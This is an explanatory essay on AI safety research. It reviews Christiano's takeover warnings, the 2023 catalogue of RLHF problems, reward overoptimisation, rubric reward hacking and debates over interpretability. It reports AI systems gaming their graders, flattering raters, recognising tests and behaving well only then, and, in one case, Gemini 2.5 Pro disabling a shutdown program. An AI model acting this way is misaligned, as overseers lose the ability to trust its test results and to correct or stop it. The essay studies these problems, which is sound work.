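Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto over three evenings in November 2026. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hosts the public series. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened with his warning of a takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would have as little chance as someone trying to stop the US military. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% and said of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now".

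His main reason, that training teaches models to game their grading, was close to Cotra's. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that he also said systems detect when someone is testing them and adjust to what the tester seems to want. In 2023 he expected most of the useful safety work to come once systems were close enough to being dangerous to show interesting forms of reward hacking and deception. Systems now show both, and his estimate of the risk has gone up.

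Others find reward-seeking less frightening than the alternatives. A model that seeks only a high score on its present task doesn't need to take over the world to get one. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers could give such a model high scores as long as they see no dangerous behaviour. The model would then have less to gain from overpowering them and more reason to admit its preferences. Cotra's scenario raises the difficulty that a model might prefer to secure its reward permanently. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several other motives would be about as plausible as reward-seeking but carry different risks. Giving high scores could fail to satisfy a model with a slightly different motive.

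### Confirmed by experiment and still in use

Nobody has rebutted this objection. Raters make predictable errors, training exploits them, and at least one large training run made a model more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted. Christiano did not deny it. He was defending his research against the charge that it had done more harm than good, and a person could accept his whole defence and still think that RLHF teaches models to please the grader.

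Developers have fixed part of the problem. Once they know of a specific error, such as flattery, they can measure it and train against it, and GPT-5 is less sycophantic than the April 2025 update. Inoculation prompting also makes cheating less damaging when it happens. Neither method stops a model from aiming for the grader's approval, and Wen and colleagues showed that raters can miss the errors that matter most. The field accepts this remaining part of the objection but still uses RLHF.

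The widespread use of RLHF does not answer the objection, because Cotra expected this kind of training to make models good enough to sell whether or not it made them safe. Low rates of misconduct in a developer's tests are weaker evidence against this objection than against most, since a reward-seeking model that recognised the test would also behave well.

A more convincing answer would show that a finished model's behaviour hardly changes when its beliefs about the grader do. Højmark and colleagues' results for unmodified models are mixed. On the choice between loops and comprehensions, Kimi K2.5 shifted towards the grader by only 2 percentage points, while gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had already released to the public, shifted by 33.

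## The 2023 catalogue of problems with RLHF, item by item

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) reviewed over 250 papers and described 23 problems with RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ten concern the feedback that people give, five concern the reward model, six concern the main model, and two arise from training both models together. Unlike most objections in this field, the survey appeared in a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Casper and colleagues also presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025.

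### Tractable and fundamental problems

The survey marks 13 of the problems as tractable, meaning that better methods could deal with them within RLHF, and 10 as fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method that no longer counts as RLHF. For example, raters once trained a robot hand to grasp an object while watching it on a flat screen, and the hand learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. This problem is tractable, because developers can show raters more of what is happening. But if raters see everything and still can't tell good work from bad, the problem is fundamental, because RLHF learns only from their judgement.

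An appendix gives a reason for each label, often in a single sentence. Casper and colleagues call the distinction soft and several of the cases marginal. The labels indicate little about how hard a problem is. They class jailbreaks as tractable, although they admit that nobody has guaranteed resistance to realistic attacks. They class the difficulty of representing a whole society with one reward model as fundamental, but they call it a limit of AI alignment in general, so giving up RLHF would not remove it. Calling a problem "fundamental" therefore was not meant to imply that it was fatal to RLHF. They expected developers to keep using RLHF and to add other safety measures with different weaknesses.

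### Scarce experts and raters who disagree

Two of the fundamental problems concern the shortage of skilled feedback. People judge difficult work badly even when they have time. In one experiment cited by the survey, evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Good feedback is also expensive, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between careful ratings and many ratings. Developers therefore tend to collect less feedback on long conversations.

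One response is to have experts write down what a good answer contains instead of rating every answer. For HealthBench, a medical test, doctors wrote separate criteria for each of 5,000 conversations, and an AI judge can apply them to any number of answers. Developers now also train models on such criteria, called rubrics, some of which other models write. This saves expert time, but it doesn't help with work that no expert can assess. The field now treats this as a research problem, which debate and other scalable oversight methods are meant to solve.

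Raters also disagree. In three well-known RLHF projects, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. The usual reward model treats disagreement as random error, so it learns the majority's preference. Suppose answer A is worth 1 point to 70% of users and nothing to the other 30%, while answer B is worth 0.6 points to everyone. Most raters will choose A, so the reward model will score A higher.

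According to *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025), Chakraborty and colleagues proved in 2024 that a single reward model cannot capture preferences as varied as people's. Results like this led to MaxMin-RLHF, which models several groups of users and trains for whichever group is worst off. In the example, it would choose B because A gives one group nothing. But a developer has to identify the groups first, and people can dispute the choice to put the worst-off group first. Casper and colleagues had already said that no algorithm can align one system with groups whose views conflict. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* still describes a single reward model as typical of current practice. Researchers have partly solved the problem in theory, but developers have mostly accepted it.

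### Reward models that learn the wrong lesson

A reward model can go wrong even if every label is correct, because many rules fit the same examples. If the longer answer is usually the better one in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length. Training a language model on that reward then produces answers longer than any in the data, and at those lengths, longer answers are no longer usually better. The survey calls this misgeneralisation and classes it as a fundamental problem, since no finite set of examples covers everything a model might write.

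The best-known remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without ending it. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately on preferences. Even then, all the members sometimes made similar mistakes.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the pattern mathematically. Suppose four reward models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the error to 2/√4, or 1 point. But if all four overrate long answers by 3 points, the average does too, and adding more models with the same bias doesn't reduce it.

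Correcting a known bias directly can also give disappointing results. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added a correction for length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), but performance still declined with too much training, perhaps more than before. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise argues that removing one bias redirects the pressure of training elsewhere. These remedies have only partly fixed the problem, and the field has accepted what remains.

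A related problem, which the survey marks as tractable, is how to evaluate a reward model. In 2023 the usual way was to train a language model against it and look at the results, which is slow and expensive. It also relies on human approval, the same signal that the reward model learned from, so the check can miss the errors it is meant to find. Researchers have since partly solved the problem by building direct tests of reward models, such as RewardBench and RewardBench 2. These make comparison cheaper, but a reward model that can pick the better of two answers may still fail when a language model is trained against it. Rafailov and colleagues studied three methods that use an implied reward instead of a separate reward model. In two of them, the accuracy of that reward had little or no relation to the quality of the trained model. In the third, the relation disappeared among models of the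 same size.

### Reward that rises and then falls

The item in the catalogue with the most exact evidence is overoptimisation, in which training against an imperfect reward model eventually makes the real results worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the year before the survey appeared. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They had it label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a language model against one of the smaller models. They then used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

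The distance d between the new language model and its starting point is the square root of their KL divergence. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become, averaged over all the new model's answers.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one that the small reward model scores highest. The true reward, measured by the gold model relative to the start, then follows

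R(d) = d(a − bd)

Here a is the initial rate of improvement, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's errors outweigh that improvement. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the reward is 0.9 at d = 1 and peaks at 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5 when d = 5. At d = 10 it is back to zero, so the answers are no better than at the start, and beyond that they are worse. In general, the reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

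These values make the arithmetic easy but would be hard to reach by sampling. Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5, a divergence of 25, would take about 200 billion answers per question. Their largest experiment used 60,000, which gives a divergence of about 10. They had chosen the formula for R after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for larger n.

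Other researchers later showed that the expression for the divergence is only an upper bound. Correcting it could move points along the curve but would not remove the decline, because Gao and colleagues measured the gold score for each value of n.

For reinforcement learning, the formula becomes

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

The values of a and b differ between the two methods. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reward peaks at about 1.36 when d is about 2.7, and falls back to zero when d is about 7.4. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

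Random error alone cannot explain the decline in true reward. If the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise that varies just as much, each extra point of score still brings half a point of true reward on average, so the noise slows progress without reversing it. Misgeneralisation probably causes the decline. Gao and colleagues mainly attributed it to answers unlike any that the reward model had seen in training.

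Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. A common safeguard, penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point, did no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. Their experiment also left out any gap between what people choose and what they want, so its results don't cover flattery. The models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the formulas may not hold for models that can.

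### What later work changed

If the decline comes from unfamiliar answers, developers can collect new ratings on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. The survey counts the timing of this retraining as a tractable problem. Too many rounds waste ratings, while too few let the model drift toward answers that the reward model scores unreliably. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same distance d into k rounds would add b × d × ln k to the true reward. A second round would add 0.69 × b × d, but a fourth would add only 0.29 × b × d.

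Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds of RLHF on small models, again with a larger reward model in place of people. With fresh ratings each round, overoptimisation shrank as the rounds went on, most of all when they kept the comparisons from every earlier round. For most methods the gains faded after three rounds, as the logarithm would suggest, and a little overoptimisation remained after four whatever choices they made.

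Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In their model, the best possible gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is how much the quality of answers varies, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer who allows more divergence than the data can support gains nothing and risks overoptimisation, so the allowance should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

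They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raised the square root of ln M only from about 2.5 to 3.6, and the peak reward closely followed that growth. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy labels, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that extra data brings quickly diminishing returns. No people rated answers in this experiment either.

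Another idea was to do without a separate reward model. RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting model has a known best solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ)

where π₀(y) is the answer's original probability, r(y) its reward, and τ the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works backwards from this. It treats a change in an answer's probability as a sign of its reward, and adjusts the language model directly until those implied rewards match people's choices. DPO is simpler and cheaper, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in DPO and two similar methods. When the penalty was weak, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, although DPO involves no reinforcement learning and no separate reward model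 to exploit.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that developers need both a limit on how far a model moves and a better-shaped reward. The limit does not fix an unreliable reward, and a better-shaped reward still fails under unlimited optimisation. Nobody has rebutted the objection, and no single change has resolved it. Developers now treat it as a problem to measure and keep within limits.

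### Jailbreaks and loss of variety

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. The survey reported that RLHF had not made models robust to jailbreaks, and recommended searching for successful ones and training against them. That work may never be finished. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training makes refusals more likely without removing the ability to produce harmful content, so it is unlikely to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Shone and Dunlap's tests of "unlearning", a different kind of training, suggest a similar limit. Developers can repair a model against known attacks, but RLHF remained in use without a general solution, so the wider objection was absorbed.

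RLHF also makes a model's answers less varied. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it narrowed the range of political views that models expressed and made GPT-4's confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right. The formula behind DPO shows how variety can shrink. If a model is equally likely to give either of two good answers, and the reward model scores one of them one point higher, that answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when τ = 1. When τ = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

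Less variety isn't always bad. A model that is 90% sure the answer is yes should say "probably" every time, instead of saying "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth. But someone who asks for ten short stories wants ten different ones. The survey describes the problem as tractable because developers could train a model to match a chosen mix of answers where variety matters. This objection was also absorbed, but its cause remains, because the usual objective still rewards high scores and penalizes moving away from the starting model. A stronger penalty preserves more variety but also limits how much the model can improve.

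### AI judges, written principles and automatic checks

Some of the problems matter less now because people rate a smaller share of the answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model does the rating. One early version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, used a fixed list of written principles to guide training. With rubrics, an AI judge now gets a separate list of criteria for each question. In mathematics and programming, developers often need no judge, because a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run tests on the code.

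Automatic checks and AI feedback based on written principles avoid the problems the survey lists with tired, unrepresentative or malicious raters. Automatic checks avoid disagreement only because they are limited to questions that cause little of it, such as sums, which have one right answer. Where people do disagree, whoever writes the principles makes the choice instead of the raters.

Casper and colleagues listed AI feedback as a possible remedy but doubted that it could be a complete one. In three experiments they cite, people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. The model that gives the feedback also has to be aligned first. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the concern that AI feedback can inherit or amplify that model's biases.

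*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. The same description applies to the human's rating in the earlier example of the flattered business plan.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. An AI judge decided which rubric criteria each answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the rubric's total weight. Three stronger models then checked the judge's decisions. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. The share of the judge's newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from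 39% to 65%. Typically, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one.

With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, this figure stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. But a judge can accurately apply a poor rubric. When the three checking models compared medical answers using the rubrics, they chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics they chose the original model's answer on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out.

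Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version only once, and their checkers were also AI models, which may miss the same errors as the judge. Even so, the old problem had clearly returned, and both the written criteria and the judge contributed to it. One proposed fix, rubric dropout, leaves out some criteria at random at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts.

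Automatic checks leave less room for bias, but models can cheat them too, as the coding experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues showed. The replacements have made feedback cheaper and, for some questions, much more accurate, but a high score can still differ from a good result, which the survey described as a fundamental problem.

### The request for disclosure

Casper and colleagues also asked companies that use RLHF in high-stakes applications to tell the public or auditors how they do it. Companies would report how they chose and trained their raters, selected the examples the raters saw, and checked the raters' consistency, as well as what kind of feedback the raters gave. They would also report how the reward model handles disagreement between raters and how it performs in tests, including deliberate attempts to make it fail. The list also includes tests of the finished model, audits,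 expected risks, and plans for dealing with failures after release. Casper and colleagues thought companies could publish most of this without revealing how to build a more capable model, and could show the rest to auditors in private.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" called for companies to disclose details of their RLHF training before anything went wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission was asking OpenAI similar questions at the time, but only after problems with ChatGPT.

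Developers have since published some of this information piecemeal. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and Anthropic reported signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader during training. Both disclosures are useful and overlap with the list, though this is not evidence that the survey prompted them. They cover one failure and one model, whereas Casper and colleagues wanted regular reports on the whole process.

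The list now needs additions. It covers human raters in detail, but for a model trained on rubrics, an auditor would also need to know which model acted as the judge, who wrote the criteria, and how often a stronger judge would have decided differently.

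## The objection that interpretability has no route to making AI safe

The 2023 survey of RLHF expected developers to combine RLHF with safety measures that have different weaknesses. Interpretability is an obvious candidate because it examines what a model computes, so developers do not have to rely on how the model behaves in a test. In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety and later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, argued that there was little reason for this hope. In his post, "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", he went through Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI and disagreed with most of them.

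### The case in 2023

Segerie's most general claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. People who wanted to know whether a model would misbehave talked to it and watched what it did. If Google DeepMind ever announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, he expected that it would have done so mostly through ordinary prompting. He also argued that interpretability tended to explain behaviors researchers had already noticed by other means. Early in training, for example, language models suddenly become good at copying repeated sequences. Researchers noticed this by measuring the models' performance, and only then traced it to parts called induction heads. He asked readers for an example of a behavior that researchers had first discovered through interpretability.

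He also claimed that auditing a model for deception, the main reason for doing interpretability, was out of reach. Nanda had suggested that inspectors might catch a deceptive model by examining only some of its parts, but Segerie could not see how. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had worked out how GPT-2 Small picks the right one of two names to complete a sentence. Segerie estimated that fully understanding their result would take a three-hour video, and it explained the choice of only one word. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception, and Segerie put the field at the second-lowest.

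A deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. Hubinger had compared this to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that would seize power if it could may have made no plans to do so, because it has never seen an opportunity. Many interpretability methods also need a visible fault to start from. In 2018 Bau and colleagues removed the trees from generated pictures of churches by marking the trees, finding the units that produced them and switching those units off. But a model that successfully deceives its testers gives the same answers as an honest one, so the testers have no visible fault to mark.

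Segerie's third main target was "enumerative safety", which means listing every feature in a model and checking the list for dangerous ones. He thought this could not work even with a perfect list, because a feature is not good or bad in itself. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that spots guns in luggage. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking or a model's awareness of its own situation, combine many ordinary features. That awareness might consist of knowing the date, the place and what the user needs, and a model without those would be much less useful. He added that researchers had been labelling the neurons of image networks for years without changing how anyone made such networks safer.

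Segerie worried that interpretability could also do harm. It might give people a false sense of control or help developers build more powerful models. He thought the field drew in too many newcomers. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability. He wanted more newcomers to work on AI governance, tests for dangerous abilities, and keeping AI systems reasoning in plain English that people can monitor. He still thought some researchers should continue working on interpretability, and he found it promising to look for a system's goal inside the network and replace it with a better one.

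### Ngo, Greenblatt and Shah reply

Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with the method of starting from a desired result and asking whether the research leads there. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Ngo thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks work, which was reason enough to do it, though he accepted that too many junior researchers were choosing it. With this argument, he rejected the standard behind Segerie's particular claims but did not dispute the claims themselves. The argument may be right, but it would justify many other kinds of basic research equally well.

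Ryan Greenblatt largely agreed with Segerie about mechanistic interpretability, and suggested that a successful explanation should capture 90% of what training put into a model. A model rebuilt from such an explanation would perform as well as the original would have if trained with 90% of the computing power. Greenblatt guessed that the explanation could be at most about a thousand times shorter than the model, so for a model with a trillion parameters it would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Existing work fell far short of this standard, even on examples researchers had picked for being easy. Bushnaq's comparison later showed that sparse autoencoders did too. Greenblatt saw a clearer use for methods that study a model from the top down, since those can help without explaining everything.

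Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, answered the claim that other methods work better by saying he expected interpretability to give those methods new tools. In debate, for instance, it might let one debater check what the other was thinking about and criticise that as well as the spoken argument. It might also identify the consideration that determines a model's answer, so that testers could change only that and see whether the model went wrong. After an accident, it could help investigators tell deception from ignorance. Segerie had also complained that the work could help developers build stronger models and that training against a detector teaches a model to evade it. Shah pointed out that both complaints apply to any method of building aligned AI.

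Shah did not claim these tools existed yet. He recommended trying interpretability on practical tasks because a researcher who does not understand what is going on will fail at them. His team adopted this test two years later.

### Segerie grades his own claims

Around the end of 2024, Segerie reviewed his post and graded each claim on how likely he thought it was to have been right. The review contains about three dozen grades.

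| Probability of having been right | Claims about interpretability | Claims about what to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 5 | 11 |
| 70–90% | 4 | 1 |
| 30–70% | 6 | 5 |
| 10–30% | 2 | 0 |
| Under 10% | 2 | 0 |

He was much surer of his recommendations than of his criticisms. All three main criticisms fell in the middle band. He still thought it basically right that other methods do each job better, and could not name a realistic task on which mechanistic interpretability had done better, but he was no longer confident that this would last. He now thought it a little too strong to say that auditing for deception with interpretability was out of reach, and preferred to say that it was much simpler without it. He wrote that he might have been wrong about listing features.

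He withdrew outright his claims that the world was too poorly coordinated for researchers to do this work in public and that useful results would be too dangerous to publish. He also thought he had probably been wrong to call interpretability harmful, because it had not noticeably helped anyone build stronger models and seemed better at removing abilities than at adding them. He gave less weight to his claim that interpretability assumes an AI that is not working against the people inspecting it.

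Segerie had become more hopeful mainly because sparse autoencoders worked better than he had expected, and because researchers had learned to steer models by changing their activations. He still saw a gap in any safety argument based on a list of features. If a model behaved badly only when a secret trigger appeared, an autoencoder trained on text without the trigger would find no feature for the bad behaviour, so the list would contain no sign of it.

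Dmitry Vaintrob replied to the original post in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. He called it largely good and well argued, but disputed three general reasons for pessimism he found in it. One was that a network's reasoning can be encoded so that no tool can read it, much as a cipher hides a message. Vaintrob agreed that this is possible in principle, but argued that trained networks are a special class. Similarly, engineers routinely prove how real computer programs will behave, even though this is impossible for an arbitrary program.

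Another objection was that a complete account of a network would take too many resources to produce. Vaintrob agreed again, but said nobody needs one. An engineer can show that a bridge is stable without tracking the crystals in its steel, because the small-scale details affect the structure only through a few large-scale quantities. If deception is a large-scale behaviour in this sense, and only a handful of such behaviours are active at each word, checking for it could take few resources.

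Vaintrob had the most sympathy for the worry that interpretability will be too slow. He thought strange and powerful AI would very likely arrive before even crude tools for tracking deception. But he hoped new ideas would come soon, and compared the field to physics in the early twentieth century, when experimenters had many ways to probe atoms but did not know which were fundamental. He gave none of his hopeful scenarios more than a 50% chance. He thought one plausible scenario was enough to defeat a claim that interpretability cannot work. That is true, but Segerie mostly complained that the same people could do more good elsewhere, and Vaintrob did not argue that interpretability was more important than the alternatives.

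### Dictionaries against a simple classifier

Sparse autoencoders were then central to the work of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had named scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals. The team had no list of a language model's true features to check the autoencoders against, so it tried them on a practical task. In a project the team published in March 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by a jailbreak.

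The baseline was a linear probe, which computes w · x + b from the model's activations x and classifies a request as harmful if the result is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. The other probes worked the same way but used only a few features from the autoencoder's dictionary. The team expected this restriction to help with unfamiliar requests, because a probe that can use every activation may rely on accidental patterns in the training examples, whereas one limited to a few meaningful features should detect harmful intent itself.

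They trained the probes on 4,046 examples from a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and tested them on 3,850 examples from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test requests only looked harmful, such as those asking the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters, which does not require following it.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A single dictionary feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together fit them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information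 about harmful intent.

The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which slightly favoured the linear probe because it might otherwise have learned to detect brackets.

Smith and colleagues would not have changed direction over this result alone, but others were finding the same thing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoder probes with strong, simple baselines and found no clear advantage. Simpler methods could also find flaws in a dataset about as well. In a companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to win, reported that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared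 once they found a good baseline.

Autoencoders had looked better than this because they were usually scored on how well they rebuilt a model's activations with few active features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, later showed that an autoencoder can score well without finding the right features. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which ones the autoencoders should find. Three of the four leading designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

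These results support Segerie's claim about other methods more directly than anything he could cite in 2023. However, they concern one tool, and the linear probe that outperformed it is not a purely behavioural test, because it also uses a model's internal activations, even though it does little to explain how the network works.

### DeepMind's change of direction

The team had been scaling back its goals for some time. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, reported that Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely. In December 2025 the team explained in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, measure progress on tasks with a clear result, and try the simplest methods first, including ones that do not look inside the model.

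The team gave two reasons. AI had changed, and models now showed behaviour worth investigating, such as gaming their rewards or noticing that they were being tested. The team was also disappointed with the results of attempts at complete explanation, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and thought it would have learned more, and sooner, by testing them on practical tasks from the start. It now regarded the autoencoders as good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but less useful than collecting examples when researchers already know what to look for.

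One of its own investigations would have fit as an example in Segerie's post. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems, and asking for the next one would shut it down before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

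Google DeepMind credited critics as well as its own results, thanking Shah for "being right about many of these points well before we were" and Greenblatt, Stephen Casper, Chris Potts and others for making the points earlier. It did not name Segerie, but he had begun his critique by rereading a series of posts by Casper, so some of the credit applies to arguments he had repeated. Published criticism therefore helped change the team's direction, although the case for crediting Segerie's post is weaker than for Casper's or Shah's. The team still considered complete reverse-engineering, its older goal, one bet among several, but said that it should have to prove itself on the same practical tasks.

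Some researchers thought the change went too far. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Ngo repeated his argument from 2023, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin limiting themselves to plans that would produce results within ten years. Another commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems, called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of genius worship. The team had anticipated Ngo's point. They thought undirected research might produce the biggest discoveries, and some of them wanted more of it, but they expected plenty to happen anyway because researchers enjoy it.

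*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the new test itself. Interpretability takes a lot of resources that the methods it is compared with don't need. The projects that survive will be the ones that beat a baseline, whether or not anyone learned from them how a model works. This is a real drawback of the new approach, but the old one had a similar problem, because a team could improve an autoencoder's score for a year without learning much about the model.

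### Catching a model that knows it is being tested

The best evidence against the objection comes from models that recognise tests. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misconduct had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference between the activations they produced as a direction for awareness of being tested. When the team subtracted a multiple of this direction from each activation during the tests, the rate of misconduct rose to about 8%.

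The alternative of writing more realistic tests may fail, because a capable model could recognise those as tests too. Interpretability researchers had therefore found a problem that behavioural testing could not easily solve. Nanda opened *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on his team's new direction, with this case.

The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the method only partly suppressed the awareness. Altering a model's activations can also have side effects, and Google DeepMind noted that it is hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness or from something else. The case also does not support the plan of explaining a whole network. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5, and sparse autoencoders did not provide a better direction than one pair of prompts.

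In a different sort of test, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret objective and gave it to other researchers who did not know the objective. Sparse autoencoders helped these researchers find it, which is why both DeepMind posts name such audits as a promising use for them. An audit like this is close to what Segerie had called out of reach. Marks and colleagues could check the answer because they had chosen the objective. But the auditors knew that they were looking for something unusual, while someone inspecting an ordinary model would not know whether there was anything to find.

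### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic introduced a more general tool in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe another model's activations in ordinary prose. Kantamneni had also led the 2025 paper that found little use for sparse autoencoders.

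A natural language autoencoder has two parts, each of which starts as a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer, V, turns an activation h into a text description, which takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's list of features. The reconstructor, R, produces an estimate of the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make R(V(h)) as close to h as possible. For example, if the model represents a conversation as a test without saying so, a description that mentions this should let R estimate h more accurately than one that mentions only the topic.

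The training does not reward descriptions for being true or readable. They are readable because both parts start as language models, and they are informative to the extent that accurate information helps with rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they measured. For example, descriptions could reveal a user's occupation when the conversation only hinted at it.

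The team used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The tool found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed this with other methods. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. The audit directly answers one part of Segerie's case. He had asked what interpretability could find that prompting could not, and a belief that a model never states is a good example.

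*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the verbalizer's descriptions can include thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence. False phrases can survive training as long as they do not make the rebuilt activation noticeably worse. An auditor can check each important finding another way, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, but this is not possible for a monitor that has to judge millions of actions.

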